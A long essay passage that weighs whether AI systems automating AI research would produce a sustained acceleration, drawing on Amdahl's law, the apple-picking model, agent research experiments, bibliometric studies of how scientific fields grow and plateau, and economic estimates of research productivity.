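The workforce estimates count copies of a model as if they were different people. But a million copies of one model might all pursue the same ideas and overlook the same alternatives, because they don't differ in education, habits and hunches as people do. Greenblatt and Lifland recognise that AI researchers could each match the best human and still do worse as a group. Their thought experiment assumes that AutomatedCorp has overcome this problem.

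Copies that think alike would have a lower λ. This would shrink the initial jump and could prevent the acceleration that is supposed to follow. In the invented field with a β of 0.5, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.4 reduces r from 1.2 to 0.8. Historical estimates of r don't rule this out, because they come from fields in which the researchers were different people.

There are ways to reduce this problem. Much of AI research is engineering, and Toner and colleagues list tasks such as writing the code for an experiment, watching for crashes and fixing bugs. Copies can divide this work without needing original ideas. A developer could also use its compute to run fewer researchers at higher speed, which avoids some of the duplication. Epoch AI points out that millions of AI workers could share what they learn on the job, so the others need not repeat one worker's mistake.

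Shared knowledge reduces repetition, but it may also make the copies more alike. In the LessWrong discussion, a reader asked how a group of AI agents would discover possibilities that none of them had considered. The respondent answered that human organisations have the same difficulty, and that AI researchers should handle it better because they coordinate more easily and can run experiments on their own research methods. The respondent also conceded that the first systems to automate AI research fully might be less flexible than people and worse at noticing patterns, but make up for this with speed and knowledge. If so, running more copies would not correct the weakness, and the early pace of automated research would depend on how quickly those same systems found a way to fix it.

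## The case that other stages of research will set the pace

Researchers choose a question, design an experiment, write the code, run it, interpret the results and convince colleagues to build on them. People who hold the third position expect AI to make some of these stages much faster and leave others almost unchanged, so that the slow stages set the pace. AI research would then move faster than before, by a factor that depends on the work AI can't speed up, rather than repeating the S-curves of older fields or accelerating without limit.

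Amdahl's law, a rule from computer architecture, gives that factor. If AI makes a share p of the work s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole speeds up by

1 / (1 − p + p/s)

| Share of the work that AI does 100 times faster | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.0 times |
| 80% | 4.8 times |
| 95% | 17 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, use this law to argue that even a hundredfold gain in some parts of AI research might barely change the overall pace. The last few percent matter a lot, since raising the share of the work that is sped up from 95 to 99 percent triples the overall speed-up. The law also assumes that a given amount of progress always needs the same amount of slow work. If researchers need fewer experiments because they think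 harder about which ones to run, the real speed-up is larger.

### More papers, same progress

A year earlier, *Could AI slow science?*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, had described a "production-progress paradox". The rate at which scientists publish papers rose 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while progress stayed constant or slowed by every measure they could find, though they admit that each measure has flaws. They compare using AI to produce papers faster to adding lanes to a highway where a toll booth causes the delay, which makes the queue at the booth longer.

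On this argument, the bottleneck is largely scientists' attention. Scientists can read only so many papers a year, so when far more are published, they turn to work that is already well cited. Unusual papers are then likely to go unnoticed, which makes them risky to write, and universities that judge researchers by their number of publications add to the pressure to avoid that risk. If overproduction slows science in this way, making papers easier to produce will slow it further. Publishers already face a version of this problem, because human checking of AI-generated papers has become a bottleneck, according to *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an editorial in the journal *Science*.

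Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to widen the gap even if overproduction isn't the cause. Scientists tend to be poor software engineers, peer reviewers rarely look at code, and mistakes in the use of machine learning had affected over 600 papers in 30 fields before generative AI arrived. AI could also keep bad theories in use for longer by making good predictions from them. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' motions very well by adding more and more small circles to the orbits, but better predictions would never have led them to the right theory.

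Narayanan and Kapoor's last reason is a worry that AI could drive researchers out of other fields, as the mathematician William Thurston once did in foliations, a topic in geometry. AI could solve the problems that earn researchers credit without giving anyone the understanding that used to come with solving them. Thurston proved so many of the main theorems about foliations that other mathematicians left the field, although he thought many interesting questions remained.

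They doubt that a shortage of easy discoveries explains much of the slowdown, because new tools keep opening up new fields. Here they disagree with Chollet and Thorstad. If older sciences slowed down because of crowded journals and bad incentives, we can learn less from their history about how hard discoveries become for a company's AI systems.

It also means that such a company may not face the bottleneck Narayanan and Kapoor describe in science. An AI developer doesn't need a journal to accept an improvement to its training method, because it can train a model and measure the result. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves point out that tests and customers expose errors in industry that would persist for years in science. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the essay is about systems much like the language models of July 2025, while the AI leaders it responds to were predicting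 what very different future systems would do. The essay gives good reasons not to treat output as progress, but it barely addresses AI systems that read, check and build on one another's work.

### Society's bottlenecks and AI's own

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They sort opinions by whether people take AI's potential seriously and whether they take these human and organisational bottlenecks seriously. AI executives who expect a century of progress within a few years take only the potential seriously, as do some of the industry's strongest critics. People who defend existing professions and procedures against AI take only the bottlenecks seriously.

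Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They think people too often stop there instead of asking whether trials could be faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. A bottleneck like this delays AI's benefits but not the training of the next language model, so everything they say about institutions could be true during a software intelligence explosion.

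They take the prospect of AI automating AI research seriously and want to measure progress towards it for early warning. But they have doubts because they see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked results and how well it does on open-ended ones.

That doubt comes partly from an experiment in which Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days, $3,000 for running the models and further credits for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without human help. The original authors graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would, gave them 2 and 1 out of 6, and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions close to the original authors' own, but dropped them after tests on small or artificial datasets. They gave up their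 most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the research design, the agents added caveats and carried on.

The experiment found that judgement was the slow stage in mid-2026, but it produced only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and repeating one task with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same failures. Both companies have released newer models since, so the result is weak evidence of how long judgement will stay the slow stage.

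Even if it does, the software feedback loop could keep running for a while. It is easy to check whether a change has made an existing system cheaper or faster, and *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* predicts quick progress on that kind of work. Since A measures efficiency, it could rise steeply while work that needs new ideas continued at close to its old pace.

### The apple-picking model

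Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, put the difference between easy and hard improvements into equations. They picture the possible improvements to an algorithm as apples on a tree. Human researchers can reach all of them. An AI agent picks more cheaply but only up to a certain height. After a developer has spent x on humans and y on agents, the share of apples left is

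q · e^(−hx − ay) + (1 − q) · e^(−hx)

Here q is the share of apples within the agent's reach, and h and a are the rates at which a unit of spending on humans and on agents, respectively, finds the remaining apples. (Cunningham and Shetty write q as λ, but their λ is not the duplication parameter.) The first term counts the low apples, which both humans and agents can pick. The second counts the high ones, and no amount of spending on agents reduces it.

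If qa is larger than h, the developer does best to spend on agents first. It should go back to humans once an extra dollar finds as many apples either way, which happens when spending on agents reaches

y = (1/a) · ln( q(a − h) / ((1 − q)h) )

In an example with invented numbers, a tree has 1,000 apples, and the agent can reach half of them. For the same fixed monthly budget, humans find apples at a rate of 0.1 and the agent finds them at a rate of 1. Humans work alone for a year before the agent becomes available. The developer then spends the whole budget on the agent until the switching point, 2.2 months later.

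| Period | Who picks | Average monthly fall in apples left | Apples left at the end | Apples left if humans had worked throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 12 months | Humans | 9.5% | 301 | 301 |
| Next 2.2 months | Agent | 23% | 167 | 242 |
| Next 12 months | Humans | 9.5% | 50 | 73 |

The agent puts the project 3.7 months ahead, and the project keeps that lead, but its pace afterwards is the same as before. Running the agent for longer would gain almost nothing, because at the switching point only 17 of the remaining 167 apples are within its reach. One agent can be worth some weeks of human work, but two agents need not be worth twice as much. On a loose reading of the evidence, Cunningham and Shetty estimate that agents in March 2026 could advance leading algorithms by the equivalent of a week to a month of professional work before they stop making progress.

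The idea production equation can't produce this pattern, because it describes the state of a technology with a single number, A, so it doesn't distinguish an algorithm whose easy improvements are gone from one whose easy improvements remain. Cunningham and Shetty show how to combine the two models. In the combined model, human effort keeps its usual returns, while the returns to agents' effort fall towards zero. Agents with a fixed reach therefore hit a ceiling, which ordinary diminishing returns don't create.

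A new model that can find improvements earlier models couldn't starts another burst of progress. Developers release models so often that these bursts may blend into a smooth curve, and human discoveries also bring new improvements within the agents' reach. Salvaggio reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic roughly doubled in pace, which would be as consistent with a series of such bursts as with the start of a lasting acceleration.

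In a second version of the model, the apples are improvements to AI itself, and agents grow taller by eating them. Each generation picks everything within its reach, and the total harvest determines how high the next generation can reach. Progress sustains itself without human help only if

f · k > 1

where f is the number of apples per unit of height just above the agents' current reach and k is the height they gain from each apple. Suppose each apple adds 0.12 centimetres. If there are 10 apples in every centimetre, a gain of 1 centimetre leads to a gain of 1.2 in the next generation, then 1.44, and so on. If there are only 8, the gains shrink to 0.96 and 0.92 centimetres, and the agents stop growing after 25 centimetres in all. Since the apples may be denser at some heights than at others, progress could sustain itself for several generations and then stall, or the reverse.

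Cunningham and Shetty find signs of the pattern in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Muon, a training method that human contestants developed, cut the time by 21 percent, while two patches from AI systems saved about 1 percent each. The outcome depends on f, but the model can't predict f for the next agents, because an apple counts as low only if an agent can pick it. The model also leaves out the computing cost of experiments and the ways AI speeds up human researchers instead of working alone.

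Cunningham doesn't treat the fading burst as the likely outcome. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and a co-author list several reasons an acceleration might fade. For example, data and compute could run short, or skills could turn out to be useful only for research. They don't find the evidence for any of these reasons overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Lambert's lossy self-improvement

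The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, expects AI to become central to AI development, but with some of the gain lost in each round of improvement. He calls this "lossy self-improvement". One reason for the loss is that agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set, while the best researchers make many ideas work together in one system. In post-training, which turns a raw language model into a useful product, he says over 90 percent of the challenge is in the last 1 to 3 percent of performance. He also recalls that during his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, many people expected software to take over the design of AI models, but it never changed his job.

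Another loss comes from running many agents at once. A researcher gains a lot from three or four agents, and some can use 30 or 40, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert also expects similar agents to duplicate one another's work, which lowers λ. The remaining loss is political, because people inside a company compete for computing resources and its leaders decide what to bet on. Lambert at first considered this a minor friction, but by September he called it a major factor.

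In *Where I stand on RSI*, Lambert (2026) argues that human understanding is the key bottleneck. He accepts that designing and testing experiments will soon be ten times faster, but he doesn't expect the same for forming hypotheses and building intuition. If experiments took up half of a researcher's time, a tenfold gain there would make research only 1.8 times faster overall, by Amdahl's law. Each further step in a model's performance also takes exponentially more compute, so AI assistance may do little more than keep progress going at its present rate. Lambert would change his mind if AI made foundational breakthroughs that took imagination, and he admits that the leading companies might already have seen some that they haven't published.

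Several of these losses exist because humans are still in charge. The limit of 300 tasks a day applies to a person, and Lambert gives little argument for his claim that AI managers will soon hit the same limit. But the agents would still be similar to one another no matter who managed them.

### If AI systems do every stage

People who expect an acceleration reply that full automation would remove the human stages too. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor, which it says has not happened yet and isn't inevitable. At that point, no human would have to think up tasks for the agents, read their papers or form an intuition before the next experiment could begin. This is a good reply to any argument that depends on the limits of human attention or judgement, since those limits matter only as long as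 AI systems are worse at the work than people.

Even if AI research were automated, experiments would still need compute and training runs would still take time. Some data can come only from experiments in the physical world. New data centres need chips and electricity, and their owners would still decide how much of their capacity to use for research. More or better research labour might make up for scarce compute, but the evidence is unclear. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) fitted two models to data from four AI companies and got different answers. Cunningham and colleagues therefore object to assuming that full automation would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

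Kapoor and Narayanan add that some bottlenecks become visible only after others are removed. Few people saw the importance of good practice environments for training models by trial and error until those environments proved useful for models that reason at length. Nobody worried much about powering data centres until companies began spending hundreds of billions of dollars on them. If AI systems can clear such obstacles as easily as they write code, each one would cause only a short delay. But power plants and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of either would hold up even a fully automated field for much longer.

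## What stops growing when a scientific field matures

People who expect automated AI research to level off usually point to older sciences that did. A field can stop growing because its researchers have made most of the discoveries within reach, or because people, money and attention have moved elsewhere. Harder discoveries would slow automated researchers as well as human ones, but a shortage of students or a change of fashion might not affect the automated ones. Bibliometrics, the statistical study of science through counts of papers, authors, citations and words, offers the longest record for trying to tell these two causes apart.

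### Price's forecast for science as a whole

By the early 1960s, the scientific literature had been doubling every 10 to 15 years for at least a century. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), Price argued that this growth had to follow a logistic curve and level off at a ceiling. Science had already grown by five orders of magnitude, and two more would mean more than two scientists for every person. He concluded, as quoted by Today in Science History, that "Scientific doomsday is therefore less than a century distant." At the growth rates he had found, a further hundredfold increase would take 66 to 100 years.

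Price was less sure whether the slowdown had already begun. According to The Scientist's *Science's Go-Go Growth*, he wrote only that "perhaps" growth had slowed and was about to stop. His reasons, as the New York Review of Books summarised them, were that trained scientific workers already made up about 2 percent of the labour force and research and development took about 2 percent of national output, so a fiftyfold increase would have used up all of both. Price thought that his contemporaries' worries about recruiting scientists, managing the flood of papers and paying for government research were symptoms of a growth rate approaching its limit. The foreword to the 1986 edition, *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, treats growth's logistic shape as more important than its exponential beginning.

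The literature kept growing. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combined four databases that together reach back to the seventeenth century and found that the cumulative number of papers grew by an average of 4.10 percent a year. It grew faster after 1952 than in the seventy years before.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years |
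| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years |
| Whole record | 4.10% | 17.3 years |

At the post-war rate, the publication total grew about fifteenfold between 1963 and 2018. Exponential growth at different rates in different periods fitted the data far better than a single exponential or a single logistic curve. Of those two, the exponential fitted better for all publications together. The logistic did slightly better in the physical and technical sciences, though Bornmann and colleagues reject logistic growth in general.

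The total number of papers in a field shows a slowdown only gradually. If a literature had grown by 5 percent a year and its annual output then stopped rising, the total would still be growing by 3.3 percent a year a decade later. The measured growth rate also depends on what researchers count. In *Growth rates of modern science*, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) measured growth of about 3 percent a year in the papers that one database listed for 1980 to 2012. Counting the references in those papers suggested growth of 8 to 9 percent a year since the interwar years. They suspected that the database listed too small a share of all papers, and that references exaggerate growth because scientists cite old work less. None of these counts shows a plateau, but the estimates differ so much that a moderate slowdown could go undetected.

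The physicist David Goodstein (1994) wrote in *The Big Crunch* that the long exponential expansion of science had ended decades earlier. Papers kept multiplying, so his claim can only have been true of some other measure, such as funding or academic jobs.

### Why the plateau never came

Baker, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Is More Science Really Less Science?*, credit the growth of universities. In 1900, about 0.2 percent of the world's young people were in higher education, and 130 universities published scientific papers. By 2020, enrolment had reached about 40 percent, and roughly 41,000 universities and colleges published papers. Teaching pays for much of this research, because universities hire scientists to teach a growing number of students and give those scientists laboratories and time for research. University scientists contributed to between 30 and 50 percent of papers in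 1900 and to 90 percent in 2020.

International collaboration also helped, by giving scientists access to instruments and skills that their own universities lacked. In 1900, 0.3 percent of papers had authors from more than one country, compared with 26 percent in 2020. But most of the growth came from adding scientists. Baker and colleagues report that the number of scientists doubled about every 11 years, while the number of papers doubled about every 12. Each scientist published about two papers a year for most of the century, and about 2.5 since the 1980s.

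In the idea production equation, this is growth in research effort, E. Price's ceiling was also a limit on E, since he worried about running out of scientists and money. He underestimated how far societies could raise that limit, but they can't keep raising it in the same way. Enrolment rose 200-fold in 120 years and can rise at most another 2.5-fold before every young person is a student. Baker and colleagues concede that exponential growth eventually slows, and note that South Korea is already closing universities because of its low birth rate. There are about 9 million scientists today, or one for every 900 people. If that number kept doubling every 11 years, the world would reach Price's two scientists per person in about 120 years.

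Price was therefore wrong about the timing of the slowdown, but his argument that human science can't grow exponentially forever still holds. That argument has little bearing on automated research, whose limits don't depend on birth rates or university places.

Baker and colleagues also dispute claims that science is running short of new ideas, but they describe their alternative as hypotheses that still need testing. Their counts of papers can't settle the dispute, because each paper adds one to the total no matter how much it adds to knowledge.

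### Scientific fields as epidemics

A single field can level off while science as a whole keeps growing. In 1951, Price published a count of the papers in one field. The number doubled every 11.8 years from about 1760, but only until 1880.

The most detailed model of such a rise borrows its equations from epidemiology. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, treat a new idea as an infection that researchers catch from one another. They divide the N people in and around a field into four groups: S could take up the idea, X have met it and are learning to use it, I publish on it, and R have stopped. With some letters changed to avoid a clash with λ and β, the model is:

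dS/dt = μN − bSI/N

dX/dt = bSI/N − κX − ρXI/N

dI/dt = κX + ρXI/N − γI

dR/dt = γI

New people arrive at rate μ. The contact rate b determines how quickly publishing researchers win over others. An apprenticeship lasts 1/κ years, though repeated contact with publishing researchers can shorten it by an amount that depends on ρ. Researchers then publish on the idea for 1/γ years on average. In the six fields that Bettencourt and colleagues studied, apprenticeships lasted between 1.4 and 5 years, and researchers published for between about six months and ten years.

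The ratio b/γ is the number of people one researcher would convert if everyone else were still open to the idea. For quantum computing it was 3.2. If nobody new arrived, the number of people learning or using the idea would start to fall once less than 1/3.2, or 31 percent, of the population was left to convert. In this model, growth ends because the field runs out of recruits. No variable represents the remaining discoveries, so the model would produce the same S-curve whether the field had endless new problems or had solved them all.

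Bettencourt and colleagues fitted the model to the cumulative number of authors in each field. They also found that the number of new papers in a year is roughly proportional to the number of new authors raised to a power, called the output exponent here. When the number of new authors doubles, the number of new papers also doubles if the exponent is 1, more than doubles if it is above 1, and less than doubles if it is below 1.

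| Field | Growth in authors | Output exponent | Increase in new papers when new authors double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prions and scrapie | S-curve with possible saturation | 0.78 | 72% |
| H5N1 bird flu | Fast, with no sign of saturation | 0.87 | 83% |
| Cosmic strings | S-curve | 1.13 | 119% |
| Cosmological inflation | Nearly a straight line for over 20 years | 1.28 | 143% |
| Carbon nanotubes | Fast | 1.32 | 150% |
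| Quantum computing | Slow for over 20 years, then fast | 1.37 | 158% |

Bettencourt and colleagues interpret an exponent below 1, where each paper takes more people, as a typical sign of a dying subject, and an exponent above 1 as a sign of new opportunities. Their cases don't support this well. Bird flu research had an exponent of 0.87 and was growing fast, while cosmic strings had an exponent of 1.13 and followed an S-curve. Quantum computing had an exponent of 1 until about a thousand new authors were joining each year, and 1.37 after that.

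The exponent also relates papers only to newcomers, although established researchers write papers too. If 100 newcomers joined a field every year, and everyone stayed and wrote one paper a year, annual output would rise from 100 papers to 1,000 by the tenth year without anyone becoming more productive. A field's problems, methods and funding also change over those years. The output exponent is therefore a poor substitute for the duplication parameter λ, which applies to parallel work at a single moment.

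Growth in the two S-shaped cases appears to have slowed for reasons other than a lack of ideas. Cosmic strings are hypothetical defects left over from the early universe. Until the late 1990s, they competed with cosmological inflation, a theory of the universe's rapid early expansion, to explain how large structures such as galaxies formed. Measurements of the microwave background and of exploding stars then favoured inflation, and fewer new authors took up cosmic strings. About 15 percent of authors across the two fields published on both, so switching was easy. In prion research, which studies the misfolded proteins behind diseases such as scrapie and BSE, Bettencourt and colleagues link the slowdown to a funding shortage in the late 1990s.

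The model has nine adjustable numbers for each field and can produce many different curves, so a close fit is weak evidence that ideas spread by contact. Forecasts are a harder test. In a paper submitted in July 2007, Bettencourt and colleagues fitted a curve that implied quantum computing would begin to saturate within 5 to 10 years, or between about 2012 and 2017.

### Quantum computing after the forecast

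In *Bibliometric analysis of topic structure in quantum computation and quantum algorithm research*, Ichikawa (2022) counted 14,085 papers on quantum computing up to 2020. Annual output was nearly flat from 2004 to 2013, then more than doubled from 2014 to 2020, growing by 14.2 percent a year. Output had already levelled off before Bettencourt and colleagues made their forecast, and it started growing again in the years when they expected saturation to begin.

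Author counts in quantum information, a wider field, don't level off in those years either. In *A portrait of the collaboration network in quantum information*, Brito, Oliveira and colleagues (2021) counted everyone who had posted a paper since 1994 in the quantum physics section of arXiv, a large preprint repository.

| Year | Authors so far | New authors in the previous five years | Average growth per year |
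|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 3,720 | – | – |
| 2005 | 10,116 | 6,396 | 22% |
| 2010 | 18,637 | 8,521 | 13% |
| 2015 | 30,009 | 11,372 | 10% |
| 2020 | 48,327 | 18,318 | 10% |

The early growth rates are too high because anyone who was already working in the field in 1994 counts as new when they first appear in the data. Between 2010 and 2020, growth held steady at 10 percent a year, and the number of newcomers rose by more in the second half of that decade than in the first.

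Ichikawa connects the revival with a 2014 experiment in which John Martinis's group built basic components of a quantum computer with error rates low enough for error correction to work. New topics also attracted researchers. The number of papers on quantum machine learning, which combines quantum computing with AI methods, grew by 55.4 percent a year between 2014 and 2020. According to *Quantum Machine Learning* (2025), there were nearly 18 times as many in 2023 as in 2015.

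Other searches produce different curves. *Development of research network on Quantum Annealing Computation and Information* (2022) counts papers in Google Scholar with the exact phrase "quantum-computing" in the title or abstract, and fits a single exponential from 1980 to 2021, with a doubling time of about 3.7 years. *Quantum technology 2.0* (2021), which covers more technologies, finds exponential growth only until about 2000, although annual output still rose 42-fold between 1991 and 2010. A curve fitted to four decades can easily hide a flat decade in the middle, and someone who had looked only at the papers from 2004 to 2013 could reasonably have thought that the field had matured.

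### Falling shares and rising totals

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a common pattern in many fields at once. They used 1.45 million articles from arXiv, whose authors assign each paper to one or more of 175 fields, from high-energy physics to quantitative finance. For each field they calculated its share of all the articles in a year and fitted a Gumbel curve, which rises quickly and falls slowly:

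share(t) ∝ e^(−z − e^(−z)), where z = (t − m)/w

Here m is the year when the share peaks and w is the width of the curve in years. Long after the peak, the share falls at a steady rate of about 1/w a year. If w is 20, the field eventually loses about 5 percent of its share each year. The curve fitted 66 of the 72 fields that Singh and colleagues tested.

Singh and colleagues tested only 72 of the 175 fields because each needed at least ten years of data and a single peak, at least three years from either end of the record. These conditions are sensible for fitting the curve, but they mean that every field tested had already risen and fallen. Fields that were still gaining share in 2018 or had two waves of growth couldn't qualify. The result therefore shows that fields which rise and fall once tend to follow similar curves, not that all fields rise and fall. Singh and colleagues themselves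 warn against treating their sample as representative of science as a whole.

Measuring fields by their share of articles makes the decline look steeper than it was. The total number of articles in the repository doubled every six years, growing 12.2 percent a year. A field that loses 5 percent of its share in a year still publishes about 6.6 percent more articles than the year before, since 0.95 × 1.122 is about 1.066.

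| Yearly change in share | Yearly change in articles | Articles after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| −5% | +6.6% | 190 |
| −10% | +1.0% | 111 |
| −15% | −4.6% | 63 |

If the total number of articles keeps doubling every six years, the number in a field falls only when the field's share shrinks by more than about 11 percent a year. The fitted curve never reaches that rate for a field with a w above 8.7 years, so the number of articles in such a field would keep growing even as its share shrank. The total also grew partly because computer scientists and economists started posting their papers in a repository that physicists had used first. This would have reduced the share of physics fields even if nobody had left them.

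Singh and colleagues also gave each paper a disruption score, which is high when later papers cite it without citing the work it built on. The average score was highest in a field's earliest stage and then declined steadily. This may mean that the most original work comes first, but early papers would score high even if they weren't original, because they have little earlier work in the repository to cite and later papers can't cite that work either.

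Condensed matter physics, the study of solids and liquids, has a similar pattern. Attaccalite and Barland (2012), in *Trends in condensed matter physics*, modified the logistic equation so that research lowers the ceiling:

dP/dt = gP(1 − P/K) and dK/dt = −sP

P is the share of scientists who work on a topic, and K is the share it can support. K falls each year in proportion to the number of people working on the topic, at a rate s. P therefore rises towards K, meets it as K falls, and then declines with it. Attaccalite and Barland expect K to fall because scientists finish many of the possible experiments and calculations, and because funders become less willing to give grants for an old topic than for a new one.

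The model combines both explanations for a field's decline into one number, so a topic that had run out of problems could follow exactly the same curve as one that had run out of funding. Attaccalite and Barland fitted a simplified version to 28 topics between 1950 and 2011, again using each topic's share of physics papers. The total number of physics papers doubled about every 16 years over that period. By their fitted rates, 11 of the 28 topics lose share more slowly than physics as a whole grows, so the number of papers on them would keep rising. For example, the share of papers on fullerenes, which are hollow carbon molecules, falls by about 3 percent a year, while the total grows by more than 4 percent.

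Some topics don't fit the model. Papers on silicon, lasers and density functional theory, a standard method for calculating the properties of materials, grew at least as fast as physics overall. Attaccalite and Barland suggest that these topics lasted because industry or other researchers needed them. Superconductivity had several waves. The field was already decades old when the discovery of materials that superconduct at higher temperatures set off a new one.

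### How far a fitted ceiling can move

When a logistic curve is used to estimate a single field's ceiling, the margin of error can mean little, as a recent medical study shows. In *Stem cells, extracellular vesicles, and cell-free strategies in pulmonary arterial hypertension*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 891 papers on treating high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs with stem cells or material those cells release. A logistic curve fitted to data from 2006 to 2025 put the ceiling at 1,391 papers in total, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1,192 to 1,687.

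Xue and colleagues then repeated the fit with data that ended in different years, and the estimated ceiling ranged from 607 to 1,391 papers. The lowest estimate was far outside the confidence interval, and the field has since exceeded it by almost half. They had calculated the interval by refitting the curve to many resampled versions of the same data. The interval therefore measures how much random variation would move the ceiling if growth were logistic and the data ended in the same year. It doesn't account for how a few more years of data might change the estimate, or for the chance that the field has no fixed ceiling.

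The annual figures show little sign of a ceiling. Output rose until 2012, then stayed at about 50 papers a year through 2025 with no clear trend. The total is therefore growing in nearly a straight line, and at that pace it would pass the fitted ceiling of 1,391 in about ten years. On the logistic curve, annual output peaks in 2020 and then falls towards zero. Xue and colleagues call the ceiling indicative and don't use it to make a forecast. The ceiling that Jin and colleagues fitted to the number of notable AI systems deserves at least as much caution, because their data stopped before the supposed midpoint.

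In the same field, ideas have changed while the number of papers stayed level. At first, researchers mostly worked with cells meant to replace damaged blood vessel lining. From about 2013, they turned to another type of stem cell, and since 2022 they have shifted to the tiny particles that cells release. The number of papers therefore wouldn't show whether these researchers were running out of ideas. The plateau may reflect how many laboratories work on the disease.

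### One field or a succession of fields

The publication record can show exponential growth or a plateau, depending on how broadly forecasters count. Science as a whole has grown roughly exponentially for two centuries. The number of physics papers doubles about every 16 years, but many topics within physics have gained and then lost share over a few decades. Any argument from this record that AI research will level off therefore depends on whether AI is more like a single topic such as cosmic strings, a field such as physics, or science as a whole.

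The boundaries between fields are partly a matter of names. In *Phylomemetic Patterns in Science Evolution*, Chavalarias and Cointet (2013) identified fields by their vocabulary instead of by fixed labels. For each year from 1990 to 2010, they grouped the terms that tended to appear together in a set of about 200,000 embryology papers, and treated each group as a small field. They then matched each field to the field or fields it most resembled in the year before, which produced a kind of family tree. A field typically becomes more cohesive after it emerges, renews its ideas by splitting or by merging with others, and decays when the connections between its terms become too loose. A count that follows one keyword would record a split as a decline, even if the same people continued the same research under new names.

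Research on large language models could turn out to be one such field. If progress depends on a limited set of ways to improve one type of model, researchers, human or automated, may use them up. AI as a whole has so far looked more like a succession, with several waves since the 1950s. Lu and colleagues found that the number of active ideas in computer science rose to a higher ceiling after each of two breakthroughs. Silicon and lasers kept growing because industry used them and researchers in other fields depended on them, and both are true of AI. That is a reason to expect people to keep paying for AI research, but it doesn't guarantee that researchers will keep finding improvements.

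The wider comparison is more useful for the feedback loop in automated research, provided that AI systems can do the whole job of research. Software quality, A, rises no matter which method an improvement comes from. If one method stopped improving, automated researchers could switch to another without waiting years for new students to train. The narrower comparison would apply to systems that can refine an existing method but can't start a new line of research.

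Starting a field seems to require different people than extending it. Singh and colleagues found that papers from a field's earliest stage had about two authors on average, compared with 4.5 in the latest stage. The early authors had also published in about 17 fields during their careers, and the late ones in eight. A language model is trained on a wider range of text than any of these researchers has read, but breadth alone may not be enough to start a field. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested in mid-2026 proposed promising directions, then dropped them after small trials.

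A succession of fields can also stall for years between one wave and the next. Baker and colleagues mention the "AI winter", when ideas from the mid-twentieth century could not be used until capable computers existed. Quantum computing was flat for a decade before the 2014 experiment. The publication record alone can't show why these stalls ended, but better hardware came just before both revivals. More researchers, human or automated, would have shortened the stalls only if they had produced the hardware sooner.

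## Whether ideas are running out

Counts of papers and authors can't show how much each researcher achieves, so economists have tried to measure progress itself and divide it by the amount of research behind it. In most of the cases they have examined, this ratio has fallen for decades. Good ideas may be getting scarcer, which would affect automated researchers too. But the ratio would also fall if good ideas were just as plentiful and human researchers had become worse at finding them.

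### Progress per researcher

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured progress per researcher in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual firms and the whole US economy. The *American Economic Review* published the paper in 2020. It defines research productivity as

((dA/dt) / A) / S

The numerator is the technology's growth rate, and S is the effective number of researchers. To find S, Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the average income of men with at least a bachelor's degree, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Spending on laboratory equipment therefore counts as extra researchers. If a field expands by hiring less able people at lower pay, S rises by less than the headcount.

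Moore's law is the simplest case. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, which is 35 percent a year with continuous compounding. Research effort at chip companies grew 18-fold over the same period. Research productivity, the growth rate per unit of effort, therefore fell to one-eighteenth of its 1971 level. That is a decline of 6.8 percent a year, or a halving about every ten years.

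Chips kept improving at the same pace because companies kept adding researchers. Bloom and colleagues estimate a difficulty parameter β of 0.2 for chips. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, then with that β chips would have improved about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-millionfold.

The factor of 18 depends on whose research counts. Weighting each company's spending by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors lowers the factor to 8. Counting only Intel raises it to 347, but Intel did 0.4 percent of the industry's research in 1971, so its effort grew far faster than the industry's.

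| Case | Period | Growth in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | Fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | Fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | Fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | Rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
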